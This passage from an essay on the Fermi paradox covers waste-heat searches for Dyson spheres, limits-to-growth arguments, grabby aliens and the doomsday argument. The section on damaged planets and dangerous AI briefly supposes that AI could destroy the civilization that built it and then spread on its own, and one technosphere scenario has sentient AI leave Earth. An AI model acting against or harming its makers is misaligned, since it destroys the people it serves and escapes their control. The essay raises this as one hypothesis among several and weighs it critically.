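where 1,361 is the strength of sunlight there in watts per square metre. Such a shell would glow most brightly at an infrared wavelength of about 7 micrometres. The method requires no guess about what aliens want, only that they use a lot of energy and can't avoid producing heat.

Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) looked for this heat in about 100,000 galaxies observed by NASA's WISE satellite, a thousand times as many as the only earlier search covered. No galaxy turned more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat, and only 50 were bright enough in the infrared to be turning more than 50% of it. Dust warmed by young stars glows at the same wavelengths and probably explains those 50. Finding none above 85% makes us 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 33,000 such galaxies exceed that level. Wright and colleagues also suggested, based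 on the survey's first results, that physics may offer no easily tapped source of "free" energy, since a civilization using one would still give off heat.

*Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) reached an even stronger conclusion, that not one galaxy in millions contains such a society. The search covered roughly three million galaxies and could have detected one like the Milky Way more than two billion light-years away. But according to *When Galaxies Glow with Industry* (2026), its results apply only to galaxies that are completely cloaked and very cold.

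Searches of single stars have produced candidates, but these now look weaker. *Project Hephaistos* (2024) examined about five million stars for partial Dyson spheres. It found seven small red stars, all within 1,000 light-years, that had more infrared light than expected. Dyson spheres capturing 7% to 17% of the starlight would fit the data. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) then observed two of the seven with the James Webb Space Telescope, and in both cases the extra light came from a distant galaxy almost directly behind the star. The earlier images, from the WISE space telescope, were too blurred to separate the star from the galaxy.

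Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) still found no clear explanation for the other five. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) describes an easier test, which is to check whether the infrared light comes from the same position as the star. Most of the candidates show a shift, and several have a radio source nearby. Both findings suggest background galaxies. A coincidence that affects only one star in 700,000 would produce about seven false alarms among five million stars.

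These searches rule out growth that continues almost to the physical maximum, but not much else. Even in galaxies with little dust, where the method works best, it detects waste heat only if the heat equals at least a few percent of the starlight. A civilization using 1% of the Milky Way's light would control the power of a billion Suns and could still go unnoticed. None of these surveys could detect a civilization that stopped growing when its planet became too hot.

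### Do fast growers die young?

*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) attributes the silence to limits on growth. The Fermi paradox is that filling a galaxy seems easy, yet we see no one who has done it. The usual argument assumes that aliens expand exponentially, as people have on Earth. According to the paper, exponential growth uses up resources, so a fast-growing civilization must either slow down or collapse. The civilizations that last grow slowly and haven't had time to reach us. A fast grower might even have filled the galaxy and then collapsed, leaving ruins that nobody has found.

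The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner made a similar argument in 1975. According to *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018), he concluded that civilizations survive only if they carefully limit their own growth. Dutil and Dumas compare such civilizations to species in stable environments, which have few offspring and keep their numbers close to what the environment can support. They expect lasting civilizations to be complex, efficient and barely growing.

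The main objection is that one exception would be enough to fill the galaxy. Wright and colleagues use the term "monocultural fallacy" for applying an explanation that might suit one culture to every culture of every species for all time. If 1,000 civilizations each had a 99% chance of ending early, the chance that they all did would be 0.004%. For a 50% chance that they all ended early, each would need a 99.93% chance of doing so.

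They also argue that settlement doesn't require fast growth. If ships travel no faster than today's space probes, cover at most 33 light-years, and leave each settled system once every 10,000 years, the whole Milky Way would fill up in at most a billion years, a tenth of its age. This would work even if each settlement's population and energy use stayed constant, because stars drift relative to one another, which brings new ones within range and carries the inhabitants of settled ones around the galaxy.

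For the sustainability solution to explain the silence, the number of settlements has to stop growing almost completely. Going from one settled system to a hundred billion takes 37 doublings. Even at ten million years per doubling, or growth of 0.000007% a year, that would take 370 million years, so slow growth is not enough to explain the silence.

A collapse doesn't solve this either, because it can't easily spread between settlements around different stars. The same problem weakens another explanation for the silence, the light cage limit, which is the size at which exponential growth would need ships faster than light. The sustainability solution works best if civilizations collapse or lose interest before they build their first lasting settlement around another star. Wright and colleagues assume that such settlements are possible, which is plausible but unproven.

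### Could civilizations grow like cities?

In 2022, Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett proposed a reason why fast growth might end badly everywhere. They treat a planetary civilization as one enormous city and apply a growth law that Luís Bettencourt, Geoffrey West and their coauthors published in 2007. Bettencourt and West found that the output of a city with N people, measured by things such as wages and patents, is roughly

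Y = Y₀N^β

with β around 1.15 and Y₀ a constant. A city twice as large therefore produces about 2.2 times as much, or 11% more per person.

Suppose it costs R a year to maintain each person and E to add a new one. The city spends everything it produces on these two things:

Y₀N^β = RN + E(dN/dt)

Rearranging gives the percentage growth rate:

(dN/dt) / N = (Y₀N^(β−1) − R) / E

If β is below 1, growth slows to zero at a ceiling, and if β equals 1, growth is exponential. If β is above 1, a city that produces more than it needs for maintenance grows faster as it gets bigger. Once maintenance is a small part of the total, the city's growth follows the hyperbolic equation with ε = β − 1, or 0.15. If growth starts at 2% a year, the city's size would become infinite after 1 / (0.15 × 0.02), or about 333 years.

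The city would run out of resources before the singularity and start to collapse, unless a major innovation changed the constants and restarted the process. But each restart gives the city less time than the last. For the same constants, the time to the singularity is proportional to N^(−0.15), where N is the city's population, so it falls by 29% when the city becomes ten times larger. If the first innovation lasts 100 years and the city grows tenfold between innovations, the second lasts 71 years, the third 50 and the tenth four and a half. Even an infinite series of these innovations would last only 342 years in total.

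Wong and Bartlett conclude that a growing civilization eventually can't innovate fast enough and burns out, unless it sees the danger and chooses stability over growth, which they call a "homeostatic awakening". Both outcomes would leave little for us to detect.

The mathematics is sound, but the analogy between cities and a planetary civilization is weak. The value of 1.15 comes from comparing large and small cities at the same time, which doesn't show that one city follows this curve as it grows. Large cities also attract people and companies from elsewhere, which a whole planet can't do. In the only planetary civilization we can check, growth in population and output has slowed since the 1960s without a collapse, so a late innovation might mean slower growth rather than collapse.

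### Damaged planets and dangerous AI

Adam Frank and his coauthors (2018) modelled a civilization together with its planet. In their equations, energy use lets the population grow but also degrades the planet's environment, which raises the death rate. The population can switch to a less harmful energy source when conditions get bad enough.

In some runs the population levels off smoothly, and in others it overshoots and settles at a lower level after losing as much as 70% of its people. It can also collapse completely, sometimes even after the civilization switches to the better source, because the planet is already changing too fast for the switch to stop it. The cause is the same kind of delay that produces overshoot in World3. The model shows how an early peak could happen on many planets, but it can't show how often this happens because we have no data on any other civilization.

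The astronomer Michael Garrett suggested in 2024 that artificial intelligence could be the Great Filter. He argues that AI improves quickly while a self-sufficient settlement on another world takes a long time to build, so a civilization would face the danger from AI while everyone still lived on one planet. Garrett estimates that technical civilizations typically last less than 200 years, which would make the silence unsurprising even if many of them arise.

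An AI that destroyed its makers could explain why biological civilizations disappear, but it might then expand by itself. Wright and colleagues make the same point about fleets of self-replicating machines sent to wipe out life, which would themselves be a civilization spread across the galaxy. AI explains the silent sky only if it also breaks down, stays at home or leaves no visible trace. Garrett's figure of 200 years for how long technological civilizations last isn't a measurement, because nobody has observed one from beginning to end.

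### Ten futures for Earth

Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, tried to describe a wider range of futures for human technology 1,000 years from now, without assuming exponential growth. They combined two types of economy, four distributions of political power and two forms of society in 16 ways. They then paired each of these with 360 combinations of five properties of technology, such as where it is located and whether it can act without people, which gave 5,760 possible futures.

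They then removed combinations that seemed inconsistent, such as a single ruler in a society without a hierarchy. This left three social and 11 technological combinations. After merging similar ones and checking which pairs were compatible, they had 10 scenarios. The AI model Claude drafted descriptions and listed arguments for and against each pair, but it made some mistakes, and the researchers made the final choices.

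A follow-up with the same main title, *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2025), lists the energy use in each scenario. The table compares these figures with today's.

| State after 1,000 years | Scenarios | Energy use (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 3 | 1.3, 3 and 5 |
| Stable after a collapse | 2 | 0.05 and 0.5 |
| Oscillating | 1 | 3 before the next collapse |
| Growing | 4 | 3, 13, 33 and 17,000 |

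Three of the four growing civilizations increase their energy use by less than 0.4% a year, and one of these three is heading for collapse under an autocratic government. Only one scenario comes close to Kardashev's 1%, and in it sentient AI leaves the Earth, builds parts of a Dyson sphere and begins to explore other stars. Garrett proposes AI as a possible cause of the end of growth, but it is also the only source of rapid growth in these scenarios.

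Four of the ten scenarios show growth, but that doesn't mean growth has a 40% chance, and Haqq-Misra and colleagues don't claim it does. They excluded human extinction from the start and assumed that everyone uses 75 gigajoules of energy a year, about the present world average. Energy use can then grow only if the population does, which makes slow growth much more likely to appear in the results.

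The scenarios are more useful for showing what astronomers might miss. In three of them, including the one with rapid growth, Earth's atmosphere looks the same from a distance as it did before farming. Astronomers could find a planet with life and overlook the technology spread across the rest of its solar system.

### Are we alone, or just early?

Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in 2018 that the silence hardly needs an explanation. Some factors in Drake's equation, above all the chance that life begins, are uncertain by many powers of ten. The average number of civilizations can then be large even though the galaxy may well be empty. People usually put a single best guess into each factor, which gives a large number of civilizations but leaves out this uncertainty.

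For example, suppose the chance that a star produces a civilization is equally likely to be one in a million, a billion, a trillion or a quadrillion. In a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, the expected number of civilizations, averaged over the four cases, is about 25,000. But in the last two cases the galaxy is probably empty, so the overall chance of an empty galaxy is 48%. Using ranges based on current scientific knowledge, and taking the silence into account, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord put the chance that we are alone in the Milky Way at 53% to 99.6%, and in the observable universe at 39% to 85%.

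This result greatly weakens the case that growth ends early. Suppose we start with even odds between two theories. In one, every civilization at our stage goes on to become visible, and in the other, none does. Silence is certain under the second theory and has a 48% chance under the first. Seeing an empty sky should therefore raise our belief in the second theory from 50% to only 68%, a much smaller increase than the usual paradox suggests.

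Hanson and three coauthors proposed another explanation, the "grabby aliens" model, in 2021. If advanced life needs n very unlikely steps, the chance that it has appeared on a planet by time t is proportional to t^n. With six such steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Small red stars can shine for trillions of years, so most civilizations should appear long after ours. Hanson and his coauthors suggest we are early because expanding civilizations will soon occupy the universe and prevent later ones from developing.

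We don't see expanding civilizations because they travel almost as fast as their own light. Suppose one starts a billion light-years away and expands at 90% of the speed of light. Ignoring the expansion of space, its light takes a billion years to reach us and its ships take 1.11 billion, so we can't see it for the first 90% of the ships' journey. If it expanded at half the speed of light, we would see it for a billion years before it arrived.

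Hanson and his coauthors estimate that such civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that we could meet them in 200 million to two billion years. If so, an empty sky is compatible with some civilizations growing for billions of years. But they inferred the high speed partly from the fact that we see nobody, so the silence can't also count as evidence for it. Their model also depends on whether planets around small red stars can support advanced life, which nobody knows yet.

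### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie made a different argument for an early end, one that doesn't depend on astronomical observations. They reasoned that if humanity had an enormous future, we would be surprisingly early among all the people who will ever live.

About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose humanity will have either 200 billion people in total or 200 trillion, and that we think the larger total is nine times as likely. If each of us is equally likely to occupy any place in the order of births, being roughly the 100 billionth is 1,000 times more likely with the smaller total. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior odds by this factor:

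| People who will ever live | Belief before | Chance of being the 100 billionth | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 10% | 1 in 200 billion | 99.1% |
| 200 trillion | 90% | 1 in 200 trillion | 0.9% |

The astrophysicist Richard Gott's 1993 version doesn't use prior beliefs. If our place in the order of all human births is random, there is a 95% chance that we aren't in the first or last 2.5%. In that case, the number of future births is between 1/39 and 39 times the number of past births, or from 2.6 billion to 3.9 trillion. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, humanity would have between 20 years and 30,000 years left.

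Both versions limit how many people will be born, but they don't directly limit how long humanity lasts. If births grew by 1% a year, we would reach Gott's upper limit in about 570 years. A population of 100 million, with about 1.4 million births a year, would take almost three million years to reach it. So even if the argument is right, it is stronger evidence against a large, growing population than against a small, long-lasting one.

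The main reply is that we should also account for the fact that we exist. A world with 200 trillion people contains 1,000 times as many chances for someone to be us as a world with 200 billion. If that makes us 1,000 times more likely to find ourselves in the larger world, the two factors cancel, and our beliefs return to 10% and 90%. Philosophers call this way of counting the self-indication assumption.

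The assumption that our existence favors theories with more observers has an awkward consequence, which Bostrom illustrates with a "presumptuous philosopher". Two theories of the universe fit all the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. The philosopher tells physicists that they don't need an experiment to choose between them, because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true. But rejecting the assumption leaves the doomsday argument unanswered unless we change who counts as an observer. Including earlier human species, future AI systems or aliens could give quite a different result, and there is no agreed way to decide which of them to include.

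The researcher Katja Grace noticed in 2010 that the self-indication assumption, which cancels the doomsday argument, also makes the Great Filter more threatening. Under this assumption, we should favour the possibilities with the most civilizations like ours. In the example of the four possible chances that a star produces a civilization, nearly all the weight then goes to a chance of one in a million, which gives 100,000 civilizations in the Milky Way. If civilizations at our stage usually became visible, a silent sky would be almost impossible. Since the sky is silent, the assumption implies that hardly any of them do, either because they die or because they stay small.
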